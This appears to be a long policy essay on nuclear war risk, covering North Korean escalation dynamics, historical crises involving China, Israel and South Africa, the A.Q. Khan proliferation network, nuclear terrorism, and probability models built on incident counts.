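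On 25 November 2026 Kim toured nuclear plants and called for wider deployment of tactical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *NKorea's Kim Urges Wider Tactical Nuclear Weapons Deployment on Facility Tour* (2026). Days earlier he had ignored Trump's offer to meet, as PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) reports. In August Trump had cut back a large military exercise with South Korea, a reduction North Korea dismissed as meaningless.

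North Korea now also has a superpower, Russia, on its side. According to Ukrainian intelligence figures in the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026), North Korea had sent Russia at least 150 ballistic missiles by August 2025 and, by August 2026, about 25,000 troops to fight alongside Russian forces. Ukraine has an interest in stressing this threat, but North Korea's involvement is not in doubt. The American commander in South Korea said in 2025 that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile-related technology in return. Russian help has reportedly made two types of nuclear-capable North Korean missile much more accurate.

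### The fear of being destroyed first

South Korea has a plan called Kill Chain to destroy North Korean missiles if it sees them being prepared for launch. Under a companion plan, it would strike North Korea's leaders. Both plans use conventional weapons and are meant to deter an attack or reduce its harm. But they also give Kim a reason to fire early, before he loses his missiles or is killed.

The two sides could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In a crisis, Kim might move missiles out of their tunnels to make them harder to destroy. South Korea might then attack the launchers, thinking he was about to fire. Kim would have to decide, while his communications were failing, whether this was a limited strike or the start of an invasion. Kristensen and Korda note that North Korea also has missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so South Korea might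 not know which kind it was facing.

Firing first would probably end Kim's rule, so he has good reason to wait unless he thinks an attack is almost certain. If he does, a limited nuclear strike may look like his only chance of staying in power. The political scientist Vipin Narang argues that North Korea would have to hit bases in Guam, Japan and South Korea to stop an American invasion, while holding back its long-range missiles to deter nuclear retaliation.

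The United States and its allies might see an early strike on North Korea differently. Suppose an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of North Korea's roughly 60 warheads. The chance of destroying all of them would be 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, and on average three would survive. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles. With the same odds, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60 percent. An early strike might therefore seem tolerable to Washington but far too dangerous to Seoul or Tokyo. The real odds are unknown, and they might not be independent, because one undiscovered base could hide several missiles.

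Delegating launch authority makes an attack on Kim less attractive, because killing him would no longer prevent retaliation. It also creates the danger Sagan saw in Saddam Hussein's orders of 1990–91. An officer who has lost contact with the capital might mistake a conventional explosion or a broken cable for the attack he has orders to avenge.

### Whose risk is it?

North Korea's weapons give the United States and South Korea a reason to strike early, and their plans to do so give North Korea a reason to fire first. It therefore makes most sense to attribute the risk to both sides together, counting South Korea as part of the American side. North Korea is more responsible for creating the nuclear danger, because it built the weapons after promising not to. But disarmament is not the most promising way to reduce the risk in 2026, because Kim refuses to discuss it. The United States and South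 Korea can more easily change their own plans, for example by giving up early strikes on North Korea's leadership, though they would then have to accept a greater risk from a North Korean first strike.

A pair of states may also be too narrow a category. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) describes how alliance commitments could turn a North Korean provocation into a confrontation between the United States and China. Its forecasters gave a 9.2 percent chance of direct military conflict in Korea by 2030.

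South Korea could also become a nuclear state. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that around 60 to 70 percent of South Koreans support an independent nuclear capability. President Lee Jae Myung opposes the idea, but some opposition politicians renewed their calls for it after Trump cut back the August exercise. A South Korean bomb would reduce the country's dependence on Washington and add a second vulnerable arsenal to the peninsula.

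### China, 1964–69

China was once in a similar position. Before China's first test in October 1964, American officials twice sounded out the Soviet Union about the Chinese programme. Averell Harriman raised it with Khrushchev in July 1963, and McGeorge Bundy raised it with the Soviet ambassador in September 1964, but neither approach led to joint action. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify an attack.

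Five years later the Soviet Union was considering an attack of its own. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 men. China had only a few dozen nuclear weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. Later that month the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that the Soviet Union was sounding out other communist governments about such a strike.

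China's leaders agreed to talks but feared the Soviet Union would use them as cover for a surprise attack. In October senior leaders left Beijing, and the army, including its small nuclear missile force, went on alert. Nixon's secret nuclear alert over Vietnam was under way in the same weeks, so American and Chinese nuclear forces were both on alert with the Soviet Union in mind.

No document shows that Soviet leaders had decided to attack, and the hints may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate. Waltz can fairly argue that the danger of even a few Chinese bombs helped restrain Soviet leaders. But China's bomb had not prevented the crisis, and it had given the Soviet Union a target. China had started the border fight, but it came to concern both superpowers, and Nixon privately decided that a Soviet defeat of China would be against American interests.

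### Israel, 1967 and 1973

In May 1967, as Egypt moved troops towards Israel, Israeli engineers hurriedly assembled at least one crude nuclear device. Yitzhak Yaakov, a retired general, later told the historian Avner Cohen about a plan to explode one on a mountain in Egypt's Sinai desert if Israel was losing. The explosion was meant to warn Egypt and get the rest of the world to intervene. Israel won the war in six days and never carried out the plan.

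Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Israel suffered heavy early losses. According to an aide's later recollection, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. A 2013 study by CNA, an American research organisation, found it likely that Israel took some precautions with its missiles and that American intelligence noticed. It found no good evidence that this caused the American airlift of weapons to Israel, although in a popular story, Israel armed its missiles to force the United States to send them. The United States also had ordinary reasons for the airlift, including the Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria.

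The most dangerous moment came when Israel was winning. By 24 October Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, and Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own if the United States would not join it. Nixon's advisers met that night without him and raised the readiness of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. The Soviet Union sent no troops and did not respond with a nuclear alert. Egypt withdrew its request for a joint American-Soviet force, and the crisis eased within days.

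Israel's nuclear weapons were probably not the main cause of the American alert. The superpowers were backing opposite sides in a conventional war, and each feared that its partner would suffer a humiliating defeat. The same confrontation could have happened even if Israel had no nuclear weapons.

### South Africa's plan to force American help

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, starting in the late 1970s, when Soviet-backed Cuban troops were fighting in nearby Angola. Its strategy had three stages. In normal times the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet or Cuban-backed forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell Western governments, above all the United States, about the weapons. If they still did not help, it would reveal the weapons publicly, perhaps with an underground test.

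President F. W. de Klerk described much of this plan in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled the bombs. He had reason to make the programme sound restrained, but his account is plausible because six bombs were of little use against the Soviet Union unless they could frighten another country into acting. The war in Angola never reached the point where the government had to try the plan, which might well have failed. The United States had imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986 over apartheid, the country's system of white minority rule, and could have responded to a nuclear threat with more pressure.

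Pakistan's experience at Kargil suggests that a small nuclear state can get a superpower's attention more easily than its support. Fear of nuclear war helped bring Clinton into that crisis, but he told Pakistan to withdraw. There is no well-documented case of a superpower entering a war mainly because a small state threatened to use its bomb. A superpower is more likely to be drawn in by a commitment it has already made. The United States had not promised to defend South Africa, and it had close ties with Israel but no defence treaty. It has a defence treaty with South Korea and troops there within range of North Korea's weapons.

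## The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of nuclear technology

A new nuclear state can also add to the danger by helping other countries build nuclear weapons. The best-known case is the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer whose 1987 nuclear warning came out too late to affect the Brasstacks crisis. From 1987 to 2003 the network sold nuclear equipment or designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Christopher Clary, whose thesis is the subject of FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, called it "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever". But none of the three countries got its first bomb from Khan.

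Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) warned that the full extent of Khan's dealings was unknown, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly.

### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Centrifuge plants that enrich uranium can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so a country can build such a plant and leave its intentions unclear.

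Khan, a metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972 that worked for URENCO, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. After India's nuclear test of 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of URENCO's suppliers, and the next year he founded an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

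A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 1980 that Pakistan had probably obtained essential knowledge through Khan. Greenpeace (2004), which campaigns against nuclear power, blamed weak security and help from his former teachers and colleagues, some of it unwitting. *Part 1* (2021), a post on a website about proliferation, summarises a British government file on Khan's time at URENCO that does not fit the usual story of a theft. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

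Khan later claimed that Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982, according to a book review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Pakistan's separate plutonium programme had no suitable reactor of its own until 1998. Without Khan, Pakistan might have got the bomb about a decade later, unless it had put more money into plutonium. Khan may have affected nuclear risk most through his work on Pakistan's own bomb, before he sold any nuclear technology.

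### What larger powers contributed

Pakistan's bomb drew on more than Khan's designs. In a written account that the *Washington Post* reported in 2009, Khan said China had given Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. China has always denied helping other countries to build nuclear weapons. But when Libya gave up its weapon documents in 2004, American and British officials found that some were in Chinese. Many analysts think these documents described the warhead that China had fired across its own territory in October 1966. China's motive fits Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance, since a Pakistani bomb would constrain India, their common rival.

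European firms sold Pakistan much of the equipment for Kahuta. Some broke the law, but many of the goods were not on any export control list, and governments were slow to close the gaps. The United States had also helped, though more innocently. More than a hundred Pakistani scientists trained there under Atoms for Peace, an American programme to promote civil nuclear energy, according to TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam.

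In April 1979 President Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan because of its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States then needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to give Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. A 1985 law made further aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Reagan did so, as did Bush at first, but in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush refused.

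American officials pressed Pakistan in private, and the 1979 aid cut had not stopped the programme, so a tougher policy might have failed too. But it would have drawn more attention to Khan when he was beginning to sell abroad. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in 1975 so it could watch him. That claim relies on Lubbers's memory, but rivalry with the Soviet Union clearly led Washington to tolerate a new nuclear state.

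### From buying to selling

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* describes how Khan turned his buying network into one that sold for profit. He already had suppliers, front companies and practice in hiding shipments. As his laboratory at Kahuta moved to better centrifuges, he also had old ones to spare. Pakistan had let the laboratory work in secret and with little financial oversight since the 1970s so that it could evade foreign export controls, and that secrecy also made it easy for Khan to export.

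Khan's main partner, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai called B.S.A. Tahir, arranged for a Malaysian factory to make centrifuge parts. Malaysian police questioned Tahir in 2004. Their report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium*, named businessmen and engineers from Turkey, Germany, Switzerland and Britain as participants.

Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted alone and for money. He confessed on television in February 2004, and Nuclear Monitor (2004) reported that President Musharraf quickly pardoned him and ruled out an independent inquiry. In 2008 Khan withdrew the confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Both men had obvious motives, Khan to shift the blame and Musharraf to contain it. Private profit explains the Libyan sales fairly well but the North Korean ones less well, because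 Pakistan's government was buying missiles from North Korea in the same years.

### Libya and the end of the network

Libya is Khan's best-documented customer because it later opened its programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) dates Libya's dealings with Khan to January 1984, when he offered to sell it enrichment technology. Libyan officials declined because they thought the project too demanding. They bought information from him between 1989 and 1991, but felt that they had overpaid.

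Libya returned to Khan in 1995, received its first 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, and got one to work in October 2000. It then ordered 5,000 of a better model and later doubled the order. Parts arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but never everything needed to finish a machine. The network also supplied documents on weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not make the components.

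American intelligence had informants in the network by October 2003, when American and allied officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and removed thousands of centrifuge parts made at the Malaysian factory. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its programme, after secret talks with Britain and the United States that had begun in March. The seizure therefore cannot have been Libya's original reason, though it made the programme much harder to deny. Khan lost his post in January 2004 and spent the next five years under house arrest.

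Historians disagree about how close Libya came to building a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied the programme's internal workings, stresses that Libya's government was too weak to manage a complex technical project, whatever equipment it bought. Others point out that the network was selling something close to a complete plant, with a workshop and foreign experts, and might have finished it in a few more years. The first view fits the record better, because Libya had almost nothing working after nearly 20 years. But the early failures were partly Libya's choice, and the large deliveries had only just begun when the network collapsed.

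### North Korea

North Korea's first bombs used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan did not make it a nuclear state. But he helped give it a second source of bomb material, uranium enriched in a plant that is easier to hide than a reactor. Musharraf wrote in his memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

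The two dozen centrifuges that Khan supplied to North Korea could not enrich much uranium, but engineers could copy them. Some analysts think that these samples, together with training at Kahuta, saved North Korea years of work. Others give more weight to its own purchases abroad and its skilled engineers. Either way, enrichment has probably allowed North Korea to build more warheads than its one small reactor could have supported. Khan's contribution is impossible to measure, because no inspector has been in the country since 2009.

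### Iran

According to the IAEA (2007), members of the network gave Iranian officials a handwritten, one-page offer of equipment and designs in 1987, which Iran showed to inspectors in 2005. Iran says it took only drawings and parts of one or two centrifuges. The IAEA also obtained a letter that the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had sent to the prime minister about the purchase, so Iran's government, unlike Pakistan's, does not dispute that it approved the deal. Iran bought more parts and a newer design in the mid-1990s. It told the IAEA (2005) that it had bought other items in the 1987 offer directly from other suppliers.

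Khan's importance to Iran is harder to judge than his importance to Libya, because Iran did build a working programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen* reported in 2003 that, according to diplomats, Iran's centrifuges used the same URENCO-based designs as Pakistan's. A proven design and the names of willing suppliers must have spared Iran much trial and error. But the machines were unreliable, and Iran did not begin enriching on any scale until about 20 years after the first deal. The physicist Scott Kemp, who has compared many national centrifuge programmes, argues that even fairly poor countries could develop basic machines without foreign help. If Kemp is right, Khan saved Iran several years in developing a technology that it could eventually have developed without him.

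The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb. It accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium close to weapons grade.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Since then, inspectors have been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the stockpile as 440.9 kilograms. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

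The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that this war too has damaged nuclear facilities. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to follow. But Iran would allow them only after a final deal, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed in July, and the 60 days set aside for negotiations ended in August without an agreement.

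By November, inspectors had visited only one Iranian site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Reuters reported that the IAEA did not know exactly where another enrichment plant was, which Iran had declared the day before the 2025 bombing began. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump is threatening more attacks.

Iran has not announced a decision to build a bomb. According to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), its top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said in September that the country still followed Khamenei's religious ban on nuclear weapons and had not decided whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He added that nobody knew what would happen in future. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate over both the ban and the treaty.

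Iranians who want a bomb can point to Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003 and whose ruler died in a NATO-backed uprising in 2011, and to North Korea, which tested a bomb and has not been invaded. Their opponents can reply that Iran's nuclear progress provoked the attacks, and that a race for a bomb might provoke another attack before Iran had built one. The damage from the bombing would slow such a race, but it has also made it harder for outsiders to know whether one has begun.

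### Could terrorists get a bomb?

Many people feared that a network willing to sell to Libya might also sell to terrorists, who are hard to deter because they have no territory to threaten. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the political scientist Graham Allison judged that, under existing policies, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not. No such attack happened, though governments improved security in the meantime.

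The most worrying contact took place outside Khan's network, in August 2001, when two retired scientists from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed nuclear weapons. Neither was a bomb designer, and by most accounts they told bin Laden that getting the fissile material would be the hard part. Pakistan detained both men that October. The meeting is good evidence that al-Qaeda wanted a bomb, but it also suggests that the group was a long way from having one.

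Libya had oil money, territory and nearly 20 years, but it could not turn Khan's goods into a working enrichment plant. A terrorist group would therefore almost certainly have to steal or buy finished material. The political scientist John Mueller lists 20 obstacles that the group would then have to overcome, from corrupting insiders to smuggling the weapon to its target. If it had an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. That figure is too low, because a group skilled enough to overcome the first ten would have a better than even chance at each of the rest.

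A government could give terrorists a nuclear weapon, but it would be risking its own survival. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that investigators had identified the culprits in 97 percent of past terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Few states sponsor terrorists and fewer have nuclear material, so there would be few suspects after a nuclear attack.

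Theft is more plausible than a gift, and Russia and the United States hold the largest stocks. Security collapsed at many Soviet sites when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the United States spent years helping to restore it. One crude bomb in a city might kill 100,000 people or more, still well below the 10-million threshold for a catastrophe. It could pass that threshold only by setting off a war between states.

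### Slow effects

Khan's network traded for about 16 years without creating a new nuclear state. If Iran eventually acquired nuclear weapons, the number of pairs of nuclear states would rise from 36 to 45, but only two of the nine new pairs, those with Israel and the United States, have a recent history of war. This kind of spread adds only a few possible nuclear wars at a time and gives governments years to intervene. They may have less time in future. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form, which is easy to copy and almost impossible to recall.

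The delay also makes responsibility hard to assign. The June 2025 bombing of Iran came 38 years after Khan's associates made their first offer. In between, Iranian leaders chose to enrich uranium far beyond the needs of their power station, Trump left the 2015 agreement, and Israel decided to attack. Khan's sale made that war more likely, but nobody can say by how much. By contrast, the false alarm of November 1979 could have led to a full-scale nuclear war within the hour, and the cause would have been much easier to identify.

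## Incident counts and the probability models built on them

Several researchers have listed the false alarms, accidents and crises of the nuclear age, and a few have used such records to estimate a yearly probability of nuclear war. The lists are incomplete and the incidents were not equally dangerous, so one cannot compare the superpowers with the new nuclear states simply by counting. The counts are still a useful check on impressions that come from a few famous cases.

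### Three lists of near-misses

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report for the London research institute Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues describe 13 cases in which they think a state came near to using nuclear weapons. Nine involved American, Soviet or Russian forces, two involved India and Pakistan, one involved Israel and one involved Britain. The British case is the alert of October 1962, so ten of the 13 belong to the rivalry between NATO and Moscow. Four date from October and November 1962. The list leaves out accidents with weapons. It also leaves out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because the evidence suggested to Lewis and colleagues that strategic hedging by both sides, rather than misperception, had driven the escalation.

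Baum and colleagues, at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, include a much wider range of incidents. Their 60 incidents run from 1945 to early 2018 and include the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, crashes of nuclear-armed bombers, and attempts by terrorist groups to buy uranium. They do not rate how close each one came to nuclear war, because experts disagree about it.

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and rates them all between "not-so-close" and "very distant". Tertrais concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful.

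Tertrais examines largely the same kinds of events as Lewis and colleagues, and both give human judgment much of the credit for the outcome. Lewis and colleagues call the outcome lucky, because some of the people involved broke the rules and others in their place might have followed them. Tertrais sees evidence of prudence. They disagree mainly about whether the next officer would use the same judgment.

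Tertrais's view fits the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 well, because officers checked their screens against other sensors. It fits Cuba less well, because American planners did not know about the battlefield nuclear weapons on the island, which limited how much their caution could help. *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck*, a 2017 study that draws on French experience, warns that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

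### The incidents by rival pair

The table below assigns each incident listed by Baum and colleagues to the two rivals it would most likely have brought to war. Baum and colleagues do not sort the incidents by rival pair themselves. The 1961 breakup of a nuclear-armed American bomber over North Carolina counts under the United States and the Soviet Union, although no Soviet forces were involved. British and French incidents also count there if Moscow was the likely opponent. The last two columns cover only the years up to 2018 in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

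| Rival pair or type | Incidents | With both sides armed | Years both armed | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and NATO with the Soviet Union or Russia | 33 | 31 | 69 | 0.45 |
| India and Pakistan | 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| United States and North Korea | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0.25 |
| United States and China | 3 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| Soviet Union or Russia and China | 1 | 1 | 54 | 0.02 |
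| Israel and its Arab neighbours | 2 | | | |
| Other wars and clashes | 8 | | | |
| Terrorist groups and theft | 7 | | | |

Some of these choices are debatable. The 1971 war between India and Pakistan counts under the superpowers because neither country had a bomb and the nuclear danger came from a Soviet flotilla sent to confront the US Seventh Fleet. The Soviet coup of 1991 is also debatable because it had no foreign opponent. Moving a few such cases would not change the pattern.

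On this count, the superpowers had an incident about every two years, and India and Pakistan had one every ten. But 17 of the 31 superpower incidents were false alarms or accidents, which are much more likely in large forces on alert. If one counts only wars and crises in which a government might have escalated on purpose, the superpowers had ten, or 0.14 a year, and India and Pakistan still had two, or 0.10 a year.

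The South Asian figure is probably too low. Baum and colleagues mention the 2008 Mumbai attacks as an example of an Indian-Pakistani crisis but leave them out of the list, which also omits the Indian raid of 2016. Adding both would raise the rate to 0.20 a year, above that of the superpowers, although a similar search might also turn up missing superpower crises. The rate is also very uncertain because there are so few events. Two crises in 20 years are consistent, at the 95 percent level, with a true rate anywhere from one in about 80 years to one in three.

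The superpowers' large lead comes mostly from the Cold War. All but four of their 31 incidents happened before the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. Between 1998 and early 2018, the list has three incidents for NATO and Russia and two for India and Pakistan.

A larger problem is that the incidents were not equally dangerous. Suppose that each of the 31 superpower incidents carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, and each of the two South Asian crises a 10 percent chance. The average yearly risk would then be about 0.45 percent for the superpowers and 1 percent for India and Pakistan, even though the superpowers had far more incidents. The chances assigned to each incident are invented, but no one has good enough evidence to rule them out.

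### What the lists miss

Baum and colleagues list 18 false alarms and accidents. The warning system or weapon was American in 13 of them, Soviet or Russian in four, and French in one. The American count is probably higher because the United States has released more of its records, since Soviet equipment was surely not three times as reliable. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a relatively large share of the American incidents.

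China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no entries of this kind. Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known Chinese and North Korean incidents does not mean none occurred. They add that officials have reasons to hide mistakes, and that open governments should not be considered more accident-prone because they publish more. Still, some of the difference must be real, since India and Pakistan keep most of their warheads apart from their missiles.

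Secrecy therefore biases the comparison in both directions, making the newer nuclear states look safer by hiding their incidents and the superpowers look safer by hiding Soviet ones. The United States has also become less open. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. This may partly explain why the lists contain few later American alarms.

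Researchers also tend to find the same incidents that earlier researchers found. The entries for eight of the 60 incidents cite the same book, Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, and Baum and colleagues drew on the lists by Lewis and Tertrais, so the three compilations are not independent. A historian with similar access to Pakistani or Chinese files might add several entries.

The list also favours memorable stories, and a tense week that produced no anecdote may be missing from it. The Cuban missile crisis has five entries, one for the crisis as a whole and four for incidents within it, including one in which a bear at an air defence site in Minnesota set off an alarm that sent nuclear-armed aircraft in Wisconsin towards the runway. More than a decade of North Korean threats has only one entry.

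### From a count to a probability

The simplest estimate divides the number of nuclear wars by the number of years. One nuclear war in the 72 years to 2018 would give a rate of about 1.4 percent a year. Baum and colleagues reject that figure as a guide to the future, mainly because in 1945 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and did not have to fear retaliation. Excluding 1945 gives a rate of zero, which is no more believable.

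Engineers face a similar problem with accidents that have not happened yet. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst, pieces of it ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. An analyst who had studied the tyre failures and tank punctures could have seen a danger that Concorde's clean record did not show.

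Models of nuclear war work in the same way. They take the yearly rate of some triggering event and multiply it by the chance that each later step follows from the one before:

rate of war = rate of triggers × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × P(step 3)

Suppose two rivals have a serious crisis once every ten years. If 20 percent of their crises lead to fighting between the two armies, 10 percent of those fights lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and 30 percent of those uses lead to attacks on cities, then the yearly rate of nuclear war against cities is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percent. The chance of at least one such war over 50 years is about 3 percent.

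If each of the three escalation chances were twice as high, the yearly rate would be eight times as high, 0.48 percent, and the 50-year chance would be about 21 percent. We can estimate the rate of crises from history, and perhaps the chance of the first step, but not the chances of the last two, because no nuclear-armed rivals have ever taken them. Those two chances are matters of judgment, and small errors in them multiply into a large error in the result.

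### Three models of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, published a model in 2008 that covers only one route to full-scale war between the United States and Russia, an escalating crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman's notes for students, explains the inputs. Three events in 50 years might have set off a crisis over Cuba: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again in the 1980s, and the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. One of the three led to a crisis.

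Multiplying 0.06 by 1/3 gives a 2 percent chance of a Cuban crisis each year. Hellman then assumed a 10 to 50 percent chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this would lead to full-scale war. The resulting chance of full-scale war is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Hellman regards this as a lower bound, because it ignores every other way a war could start.

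The model counts three triggers in 50 years, one of which became a crisis. That gives a rate of one crisis in 50 years, and the rate would be the same with one trigger or ten, as long as only one became a crisis. The first half of the model therefore relies on a single event, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between once every 2,000 years or so and once every nine years.

The second half relies on the opinions of people who took part in the crisis. Hellman set aside McGeorge Bundy's estimate of one in 100, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon's similar confidence, because neither man had known about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes or battlefield weapons. This is reasonable, but using Bundy's figure would cut the lower end of the range to 0.002 percent a year.

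Barrett and colleagues model a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires. They had more data for the first steps. Between 1977 and 1983, American warning staff held 43 to 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches. The staff held two second-level conferences in each of three of those years and none in the other four. The model assumes that a crisis between the two countries is most likely to occur about once in 50 years and would last 13 to 30 days, and that leaders would accept weaker evidence of an attack during the crisis.

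Barrett and colleagues had almost no data on the final step, a president's decision to fire. Their method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjusts for the occasions on which nobody fired. After *n* such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). They knew of only one false alarm that had led a president to consider firing, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and a single case gives an average of one in three. That seems far too high for a quiet period, since there is little evidence that Yeltsin came close to ordering a launch.

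Barrett and colleagues ran the model twice. If leaders might fire even when relations are calm, the average result is 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would fire only during a crisis, the average is 1 percent and the median 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent. The second version is more believable. They ask readers to give more weight to the ranges than to any single figure, and note that the model may underestimate the risk because it leaves out other kinds of failure.

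The model is more useful for comparing causes. In the first version, ordinary false alarms serious enough to reach a president occur at a median rate of 1 percent a year, compared with 0.06 percent for a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other superpower. Most of the modelled danger therefore comes from the superpowers' own warning systems. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the median risk of war would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

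*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) combines three routes to nuclear war: a crisis that leads directly to it, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. Lundgren uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and finds that the expected probability of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years was more than 50 percent. At a constant rate, 50 percent over 66 years is about 1 percent a year. An estimate this high is compatible with no nuclear war having occurred in that period, because an event with even odds fails to happen half the time.

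| Model | War covered | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale US–Russian war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02 to 0.5 percent |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war after a false alarm | 0.3 or 0.9 percent (medians) |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war by three routes | Just over 1 percent |

These figures overlap, but they only weakly confirm each other, because they cover different wars and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. In later work, Hellman puts the total risk of a major nuclear war at around 1 percent a year. He describes this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

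The models also provide little information about new nuclear states. The first two cover only the United States and Russia, and Lundgren's headline figure does not distinguish between pairs of rivals. One can apply Hellman's method to South Asia, where India and Pakistan have had six crises since 1998, or 0.21 a year. If each carried Hellman's 10 to 50 percent chance of nuclear use, the yearly chance would be 2 to 11 percent, about ten times the result for a Cuban crisis. The comparison is not fair, since most of the six were much less dangerous than Cuba in 1962, but the choice of which events count as a crisis can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

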